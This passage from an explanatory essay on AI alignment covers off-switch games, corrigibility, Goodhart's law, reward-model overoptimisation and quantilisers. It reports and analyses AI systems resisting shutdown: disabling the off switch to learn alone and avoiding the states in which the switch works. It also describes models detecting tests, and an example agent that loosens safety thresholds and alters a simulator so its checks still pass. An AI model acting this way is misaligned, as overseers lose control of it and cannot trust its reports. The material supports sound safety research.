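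The robot also has to use this doubt when it plans. In an invented example, a short cut across the lava is worth 1 in saved time, and the lava itself is worth +10, 0 or −10 with equal probability. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the short cut, just as it would if it were certain the lava was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the route that does best under the worst of them, so it goes round the lava.

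In their simulations, lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training map. The robot avoided it reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava in a harder version with 50 numbers for each square and no indicator for lava. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target. The training behaviour it reasoned from then followed the classifier's labels instead of the raw numbers, so the robot had more difficulty inferring which reward functions fitted that behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

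A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which brings a person back into the process.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a robot with doubts about its objective would let a human stop it as a single decision. The robot is considering an act that is worth U to the human, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act immediately without consulting her, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

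A rational human allows the act if U is at least 0 and otherwise stops it. This removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so waiting is never worse for the robot than either alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, even if the probability that it is good is close to 1.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

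0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

and leaving the decision to a faultless human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who errs one time in five stops some good acts and allows some bad ones, so leaving the decision to her is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 3.6

which is still better than acting. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good.

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs one time in five |
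|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 0.857 | 6.43 | 8.57 | 6.43 |
| 0.98 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 7.78 |

Above a probability of 6/7 (about 0.857), the robot does better by its own estimate if it ignores the fallible human. At a probability of 0.98, the human would have to err less than about 3 per cent of the time for the robot to benefit from deferring to her.

If the robot's confidence is justified, this is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. But the robot may be overconfident. If its estimate is 0.98 and the true figure is 0.6, it acts at once and gains nothing on average, whereas deferring would have been worth 3.6.

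Their own model of human error is gentler than a flat one in five, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how fast the probability that the human allows the act rises with the act's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because she responds to the act's real value, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random.

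The robot is most useful on average when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't just make it as doubtful as possible. Doubt beyond that point makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Later papers reach similar conclusions with fewer assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee this.

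### What happens once the system has learned enough

The human in the game is useful to the robot because she knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that her advantage is temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as an attempt to persuade Russell's group that its approach won't work.

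The article that sets it out, *updated deference*, accepts that an uncertain AI might prefer being shut down to pursuing its current best guess. But the AI has another option, which is to stay on, learn everything it can about the purpose by observing people, and then pursue what it has learned without them. Suppose that, in the worked example, the robot could disable its switch, study the human and then judge the act correctly 95 per cent of the time. This would be worth

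0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 15 = 5.4

compared with 3.6 for deferring to her. (The 95 per cent is invented.) The AI doesn't have to finish learning before this matters, because if it can foresee that it will later do better alone, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges the problem. The human's decision is the robot's only source of information in that model, and its authors note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide.

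The article considers and rejects several ways to keep the AI deferring. Designers could make the AI believe that observing people will teach it nothing, but then it would have no reason to expect people to do better without it. They could make it believe that human behaviour is ambiguous, and that what people do is fairly good under every purpose it still considers possible. But a capable AI could probably find something even better under all of them. If the possible purposes are making paperclips and making staples, filling half the universe with each scores higher on average than anything people are likely to do. Finally, designers could give the AI uncertainty that no observation can resolve. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, like the robot that made 90 staples, and would resist correction just as if it had a fixed objective.

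One reply is that an AI that has learned the purpose correctly no longer needs correcting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ends with the hope that designers can build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". According to *updated deference*, this would nearly solve the problem, but nobody knows how to write down a starting set of beliefs that would lead an AI there. A second reply, in a footnote to *The Off-Switch Game*, is that even a robot that knew exactly what the human valued might lack some fact that she had, so the switch could still prevent a disaster. This gives the robot a reason to consult her as long as she knows something about the world that it can't find out another way, which may not be long if it is very capable.

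Watching people also has limits as a way to learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a human whose best act for her true goal is also a best act for another goal. Even if she never makes a mistake, the robot cannot be certain from that act which goal is hers. If it is the only best act under both goals, the robot learns nothing from it. A person who acts to teach the robot can do better, as in the office-supplies example, but she has to know what the robot might misunderstand.

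The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests, because both expect a system with the right starting beliefs to lead to good outcomes. They disagree about whether anyone can supply those beliefs. If the system stops deferring to people once it has finished learning, its deference doesn't protect people who gave it the wrong ones.

### When the purpose is not among the hypotheses

A system that updates by Bayes' rule can only shift probability between the hypotheses it started with. If the true purpose starts with a probability of zero, no evidence will raise it. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game thinks the act is worth either +10 or +4, when it is really worth −15. The robot is uncertain, but the act is good under both its hypotheses, so when the human presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake.

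*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could have this effect. In its main example, the error is in the reward function, while the robot's model of the human is sound. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one run out of ten, however, a sign error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells the robot about θ will change its choice.

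An off switch that takes effect after the first move doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the switch too. In 5 per cent of runs, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these runs loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No run can gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Carey then makes the robot obey the switch automatically. The human can now order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which gets her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the states in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down with exactly what it would have received for continuing removes the motive only if avoiding those states slightly lowers its reward. If avoiding them slightly raises its reward, the robot still does so.

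He also examines a safeguard that other researchers proposed. The robot obeys a human for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts her orders. It acts on its own judgement only if the predictions were accurate. But suppose the robot cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same. It will predict her orders perfectly, pass the test and then take the worse action every time. This inside check fails because the same error affects both the robot's behaviour and the test.

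Carey points out that the cooperative approach's guarantees depend on correct beliefs about θ, but people need a shutdown button most when something else has already gone wrong. He would like a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system. He doesn't reject the cooperative approach, and thinks such a system can be described within its framework.

*Inverse Reward Design* states a similar limit. Its method works well only if the robot's initial hypotheses include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, probably none of the simple reward functions it considered would express what the designer wanted.

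Starting with more hypotheses would help, but Carey considers it intractable to reason over all possible worlds and values. The No Free Lunch theorem from the corrupt-reward model would also apply to a robot that ruled out nothing. Designers have to exclude some possibilities for the robot to learn anything from the evidence, and they may exclude the true one.

### Agents that do not want to know

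Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the off-switch result depends on how the agent makes decisions, as well as on doubt and a competent human. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but his proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that assigns any probability to updating incorrectly may sometimes do better to refuse free information.

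Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse it too, because evidence can mislead. This is awkward for the whole programme, since inverse reward design depends on planning for the worst case. Neth considers whether designers should avoid such agents, but notes that many people are risk-averse themselves and may want a machine that shares their attitude.

Neth's second objection concerns misleading signals. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, and the assistant treats all values as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But if the assistant mistakes "yes" for "no" or the reverse more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking is better (calculated from his figures). Asking matters more when there is more doubt about whether the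 booking is good for her. If the range is −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 and booking 10, and asking is better unless the assistant mishears more than about 31 per cent of her answers.

Mishearing has the same effect as human error, which *The Off-Switch Game* already allowed for, so this part of the criticism adds less than the first, though it shows how small the incentive can be. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a harder case in which the human and the AI each see things the other doesn't. The best joint strategy can then have the AI avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their shared payoff, but it can make the AI defer less.

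### Deference as a rule

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. In the off-switch game, corrigibility is a by-product of the system's doubt about its objective. Other researchers have tried to secure corrigibility directly, and *The shutdown problem* (2024) shows why this is difficult. It proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

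*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference of January 2026, replaces the single reward with five in strict order of priority. The first is for deferring to the human, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. No gain on the task can compensate for a loss on any of the others.

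The paper proves that in the partially observable off-switch game, an agent that is optimal under this ordering is corrigible no matter how irrational the human is or what each side can see. In the earlier example, a robot that was 98 per cent sure would therefore still wait for the human who errs one time in five. If its confidence were justified, waiting would lower the average payoff by 1.72, from 9.5 to 7.78. The guarantee extends to tasks with many steps. If the agent makes errors in learning the five rewards or in planning, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to those errors.

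*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* contains an earlier, partly overlapping proof. It adds a safety layer to an agent that maximises utility, and proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break it. The newer result covers agents and humans with different information.

The paper's main assumption is that the agent pursues the five rewards in that order. Someone has to define deference and irreversibility well enough for a machine to learn them, at least in the situations where safety depends on them. Whether this can be done affordably with current language models is an open empirical question. The paper also proves that no general procedure can verify that an arbitrary agent, possibly one that an attacker has altered, will remain safe indefinitely, but checks over a short, fixed number of steps are feasible. The guarantee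 covers only obedience, so the task reward may still fail to match the purpose, and the human may not notice when it does.

### The judge as a source of evidence

All of these designs still depend on a person's judgement when she demonstrates what she wants, answers questions about the reward function or decides whether to press the switch. Building in doubt gives the system a reason to consult her, which largely answers the motive argument for as long as the system expects to learn something. The system still needs an outside judge, because she is its source of evidence.

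Someone also has to judge the assumptions the system uses to interpret that evidence. The system can revise its beliefs about the purpose, but if the actual purpose isn't among the hypotheses it considers, or if its model of human error is badly wrong, it may interpret every correction in a way that leaves the mistake in place.

Consulting a person also does not help if she has only the system's own readings to go by. The Hanoi officials were in this position until they heard about the tailless rats.

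## The case for limiting optimisation and watching for warning signs

In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the value of the purpose rose from 6 to 6.64 before it fell to 4.25. Stopping the machine at 6.64 would have been an improvement, even though its proxy ignored beauty. Some researchers therefore think a flawed proxy is good enough as long as designers limit how hard a system pursues it. The limit is hard to choose because the proxy keeps rising both before and after the best stopping point.

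### Why the largest errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the purpose plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the purpose and ξ is the error. They treat optimisation as selection, in which someone keeps only the options with the highest measure from a large set, and then becomes more and more selective. They ask how well the remaining options serve the purpose. In most of their cases the error is independent of the purpose, so the measure is as likely to overrate a good option as a bad one.

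The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), very large errors practically never occur. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, so enormous errors occasionally occur. The exponential distribution lies between the two.

Suppose good options are worth 0.9, poor ones are worth 0.2, and the two are equally common. To score at least 2, a good option needs an error of 1.1 or more and a poor one needs 1.8 or more. The table shows how many times likelier a good option is than a poor one to reach a given score. (The numbers are invented. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the exponential errors have a mean of 0.5, and the power-law errors become eight times rarer with each doubling.)

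| Score to reach | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | about 1,200 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | over 300 billion | 4.1 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, the higher an option's score, the stronger the evidence that it is good. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, so further selection has no effect on the purpose. With power-law errors, good options gradually lose their advantage as scores rise, because an error large enough to lift a good option to a score of 10 is nearly large enough to lift a poor one there too. As selection gets stricter in this case, the selected options at first serve the purpose better on average, then fall back towards the average for options chosen at random.

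El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of all three kinds. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further is useless, and *strong* when it is harmful. If the purpose also has a heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. A measure whose errors have the lighter tail is an excellent guide even under extreme selection, but one whose errors have a much heavier tail than the purpose becomes negatively correlated with it. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, if the measure has an overall correlation of 0.9 with the purpose, it may be counterproductive to be more selective than about the top half of the options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

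In these cases, optimisation at worst wastes effort if the error is independent of the purpose, but it can do unlimited harm if the two are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the purpose, yet the expected value of the purpose falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

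Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that purpose and error are independent and study two cases. In one, purpose and error are jointly normal and the purpose varies more than the error. Selection then keeps raising the purpose however purpose and error are related, although the correlation between measure and purpose among the selected options shrinks to zero. They call this outcome *benign*.

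The other case combines an exponentially distributed purpose with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be large where the purpose is low. Here the purpose falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score an option has to reach and b is higher for errors with a lighter tail. Doubling m divides the purpose by 4 if b is 3, and by 16 if b is 5. A lighter tail therefore makes the fall faster, which would be hard to guess from the independent cases. The two cases show that a designer would need to know more than the size of the errors, though they don't amount to a general theory.

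A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how this might happen in practice. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever she has already seen. The measure has her original tastes right but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the purpose had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the purpose, while the one that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the purpose.

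### Language models past the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton looked for the same pattern in language models. Developers often train such models with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's judgements to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and the purpose is to give answers that people actually prefer.

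To track how well the models served the intended purpose throughout training, the experimenters used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with both the proxies and the gold model.

They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by *KL divergence*, a number that is zero while the model's answers have the same distribution as before and grows as they become less alike. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

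R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The score rises at first and falls once the logarithm has grown large enough. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). By the time d is about 2.7 times as large, the whole gain has gone. If α is three times β, for example, the peak comes at about 7.4 and the gain has vanished at about 20.

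The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning took more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the answers, and also more to make them worse, but at a given proxy score the two methods led to similar gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. Adding a penalty for KL divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

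The experimenters could find the peak only because they also had a gold reward model, which the language model was not being trained to score well on. With the proxy alone, they would have seen a rising score and no sign of where to stop. The gold model was also an unusually good outside check, because the proxies had been trained on its preference labels and it could score any number of answers.

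In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts on the answers as a stand-in for the gold score, and the formula fitted these with half the error of a quadratic curve. They also tried correcting for answer length, which models tend to exploit, but this did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

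Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise given the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The largest dataset contains 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

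where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This form explains between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers and leave the rest to guesswork. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers is on average about √(2 log N) standard deviations better than a typical one, so the gain can't grow faster than that. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, and so the useful budget, but raises the attainable gain by only about 41 per cent.

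This gives developers a guide based on a number they know. But the theory assumes that the comparisons reflect the purpose, apart from random noise. If the people who supply them share a bias, collecting more comparisons will increase the recommended budget without correcting the bias.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in different proportions to make proxies ranging from nearly right to unrelated. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they drew the worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

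They explain the drops geometrically. A policy takes each action in each state with a certain frequency, and these frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, moving in the proxy's direction raises both rewards. Eventually the point hits a face and has to slide along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one.

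This suggests when to stop optimising. Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's. While the point moves within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, it moves within 90 degrees of the true one, so the true reward cannot be falling. The method stops once the path bends further than that, because the true reward might then be falling.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that their early stopping method avoids the drop. But the method is cautious because it stops as soon as *some* true reward within the allowed angle would suffer, even if the actual one would still have improved. The designers also have to supply the angle, and they lose the guarantee if they set it too low. If they set it too high, the system stops while there is still much to gain.

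### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Another way to limit a system is to restrict the options it chooses from. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed *quantilisers* for this purpose. Her example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) is a machine that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A maximiser would take the most profitable plan it could find. A quantiliser starts from a collection of ordinary plans, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction.

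Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans that human traders would normally consider would crash the market, and that all of these look extremely profitable. A maximiser would choose one of them. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1 per cent would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, because the disastrous plans make up at most a thousandth of that group. In general, however inaccurate the proxy is, picking at random from the top fraction q multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q compared with picking at random from all the plans the traders would consider.

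Being more selective weakens the protection. If the machine picks from the top 0.01 per cent, the chance of a crash could be as high as 1 in 10. Small risks also add up. A machine that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. A quantiliser is also limited by its collection of plans. It can't find a brilliant plan that the collection doesn't contain, and if a tenth of the collection is disastrous, the top 1 per cent may consist entirely of disastrous plans.

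Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan also keep the system close to familiar behaviour in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They consider proxies that correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that a trusted *reference policy* produces. They penalise the system for departing from that policy as it optimises the proxy, and prove that optimising with this penalty improves the unknown true reward.

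A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Scale the proxy and the purpose so that both have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and call their correlation r. Part of the purpose then moves with the proxy, and the rest is unrelated to it. Let D be the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of how far the system's behaviour has moved from the reference policy. The unrelated part can fall by at most √(1 − r²) × D, so

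gain in purpose ≥ r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D

With a correlation of 0.8, a system that raises the proxy by 0.9 while D is 1 must raise the purpose by at least 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12. If it goes on until D is 2 and the proxy has risen by 1.4, the lower limit is 1.12 − 1.2 = −0.08, and nothing guarantees that the purpose is still better than at the start. (The figures are invented.)

The penalty compares how often the two policies end up in each situation and take each action there. The usual method compares only their choices of action, which can miss large differences in where those choices lead. For example, a car that constantly steers slightly to the left makes almost the same choices as one that drives straight, but it soon leaves the road. In several simulated environments used to study reward hacking, the new penalty led to a higher true reward than the usual one every time. The chi-squared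 version also depended less on getting the strength of the penalty right than a KL version did. These results are more encouraging than those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found no measurable benefit from a KL penalty on language models, but the environments were different, so neither finding refutes the other.

To judge how far a system can safely depart from the reference policy, people need to know how strongly the proxy correlates with the purpose. They can estimate this by judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour against the purpose, which takes a lot of work but may be feasible because the behaviour is ordinary.

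### Changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse

Neth considers two remedies that involve watching the system as it works. One, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is to keep changing the proxy. The designers work out each feature's *sensitivity*, which is how much a further unit of budget spent on it would advance the purpose. They give the machine a proxy that depends only on the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, hold the others constant, and choose again as the sensitivities change.

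Suppose we add knowledge to Neth's example and start with happiness at 4, beauty at 3 and knowledge at 1. The purpose is the sum of the three, so it starts at 8. Each feature costs 2 raised to its value, which makes the budget 16 + 8 + 2 = 26. Budget does the most good when spent on knowledge and the least when spent on happiness, so the first proxy depends on those two. The machine moves budget from happiness to knowledge until both reach about 3.17, and the purpose rises to 9.34. Beauty now has the highest sensitivity, so the next proxy includes it. If the designers carry on like this, all three features approach 3.12 and the purpose approaches its maximum of 9.35. (The numbers are invented, and the totals are arithmetic.)

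Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best possible state if Compactness holds. Neth objects that the procedure requires so much knowledge that designers who had it would hardly need a proxy. They must be able to measure every feature that might enter the proxy, and they can't find the sensitivities without measuring the purpose. They must also hold some features constant that they may be unable to measure.

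The other remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is less demanding because the designers need to know only whether they are serving the purpose better or worse than before. They optimise the best proxy they have until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and start again. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the start.

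This approach does require timely news. If the bad news in Neth's original example arrives only when happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, the purpose is served no better than at the start. Neth acknowledges that harm may show up late and that some features that matter may be impossible to measure. Unrelated events can also mislead an observer. Even when an observer reads the signs correctly, a law or an institution may require people to keep pursuing the proxy.

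### Can anyone find the limit in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need to limit optimisation even though nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It regards the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. It proposes that developers stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use models with too little capacity to be optimised further.

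In the invented figures for good and poor options, exponential and power-law errors give good options almost the same advantage at a score of 2, 4.1 and 4.4, so someone who had seen only moderate scores could hardly tell which kind of error was present. By a score of 10, power-law errors have nearly wiped out the benefit of selecting, while exponential errors remain harmless. This uncertainty is also a problem for the paper's own proposal, because developers who have no idea where the danger begins can't tell whether their margin is large enough.

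The claim seems too strong for errors that come from a known source. Aouad and colleagues can derive a budget because the only fault in their proxies is limited training data. The claim is much more convincing for considerations nobody thought to include.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* estimates what it would take to do without a limit. It considers objectives that judge an agent by outcomes alone, and calls the agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V. No threshold may be set above what the best policy would achieve if chosen without any knowledge of the world. To keep a fully capable agent above the threshold, the designers must convey at least

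(1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about what they want. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number v is close to zero if an agent that maximised an arbitrary objective would almost always produce something worthless. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v, and it grows as v gets smaller.

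The paper explains 1/p as the size of a contingency plan. The designers need to describe about 1/p safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular one. For a coding agent, an outcome is everything that will happen to the software. Describing one might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

The bound depends heavily on these magnitudes. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the divergence is about 4 bits and the designers need at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. The paper's enormous totals require safe outcomes to be far rarer than one in a thousand.

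The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is hard to accept, since a person who objects to one blackout will probably object to the next. A second theorem allows for clusters of outcomes that share a value, and the paper argues that the plan could still contain millions or billions of clusters. The paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

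Limiting the agent's capability changes the result. Suppose the agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it. The paper proves that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that many bits, and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law", but gives no method for finding the proxy or the level of pressure.

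One of the paper's examples shows how relying on warning signs can fail. An agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both warning signs look better, even though the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up.

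### What each method needs from outside

All of these methods need some information that the proxy does not supply.

| Method | What someone has to know or provide |
|---|---|
| Quantilisation | How much harm ordinary options do on average |
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | How well proxy and purpose correlate under that policy |
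| KL budget based on the amount of data | Comparisons that reflect the purpose |
| Changing the proxy | The value of every feature and its effect on the purpose |
| Stopping when things get worse | Whether the purpose is rising or falling |

Both remedies that Neth discusses require this information while the system is running, when it may concern states of the world that nobody has seen before. For quantilisation or a penalty, people can collect it beforehand by studying ordinary behaviour, which is easier to judge. Quantilisation requires the least information, because people can count how often ordinary plans have gone wrong even if they know nothing about the proxy's errors. But its guarantee is also the weakest, since it limits the expected harm without ensuring that the system serves its intended purpose better.

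## The case for outside criticism and audit

Even with a limit on optimisation, someone has to judge whether the system is doing any good. Supporters of outside criticism argue that this requires a standard the system is not optimising. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) applies the argument to AI oversight. Developers now organise their work around benchmarks and safety audits, and some models can detect when they are being tested and what the test is for. The article concludes that better tests are not enough and overseers also need a way to notice when their tests are becoming less accurate. Social scientists reached similar conclusions decades earlier by studying firms and public planning.

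### Asking whether the setting is right

A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this *single-loop learning*. The system compares a result with a target and corrects its actions without changing the target. In *double-loop learning*, someone also asks whether the target is right. The thermostat can't do this because it measures only temperature, while the best setting depends on who is in the room and what fuel costs. A more accurate thermometer would keep the room closer to 68 degrees but would not help anyone decide whether 68 was a good choice.

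People in organisations often have the information a thermostat lacks and still don't use it. In a 1977 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Argyris described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product before abandoning it. At least five employees had known six years earlier that the product was a failure, but their superiors passed the bad news upwards in small, softened doses. The company needed double-loop learning, but it didn't need outsiders to tell its senior managers what some of its own staff already knew.

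The philosopher C. West Churchman and his student Werner Ulrich gave a stronger reason for involving other people. Churchman helped found operations research, which uses mathematics to run armies, factories and public services better. He came to believe that planners have to see a system from the point of view of people other than themselves and their clients.

Ulrich developed this idea in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He argued that every plan depends on *boundary judgements*, decisions about which facts and whose interests count. For example, a traffic engineer who judges a new road by drivers' journey times has left out the people who live beside it. Her expertise in shortening journeys doesn't qualify her to decide whether she may ignore those residents.

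Ulrich proposed twelve questions for exposing such judgements, including whom the plan serves, how to measure improvement, whose knowledge counts as expertise, and who speaks for people who are affected by the plan but have no part in making it. Critics ask each question both about how things are and about how they ought to be. The residents can do this without knowing anything about traffic flow, because they only have to show that the engineer's recommendation depends on a boundary that her expertise cannot justify.

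*Precision justice*, an article on data and justice, describes a case of this kind. When the pandemic prevented British pupils from sitting their A-level exams in 2020, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. Administrators looked for the best way to fill the gap in their information so that young people could move on. The article argues that the search for an optimal grade drew attention away from what the system was for and whom it served. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results, so an excellent pupil at a weak school could lose a grade she might have earned in the exam, even if the national distribution of grades looked normal. Pupils protested, and the government withdrew the grades within days.

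Boundary questions do not reveal which boundary is right. The residents may oppose a road that a neighbouring town badly needs, and neither group is neutral. Somebody still has to choose a boundary, but Ulrich's method forces planners to admit that they have made that choice.

### Learning about one state from another

The robot in the shower could not discover that its reward sensor was faulty because it learned about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues call such a state *self-observing*. With *decoupled* feedback, the robot can learn about one state while it is in another. For instance, a person might carefully evaluate an earlier situation for the robot, or it might read stories about how people regard different acts.

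Suppose the robot moves between a kitchen, a hall and a shower, whose true rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. It knows that at most one of these places corrupts the reports it receives there. (The numbers are invented.)

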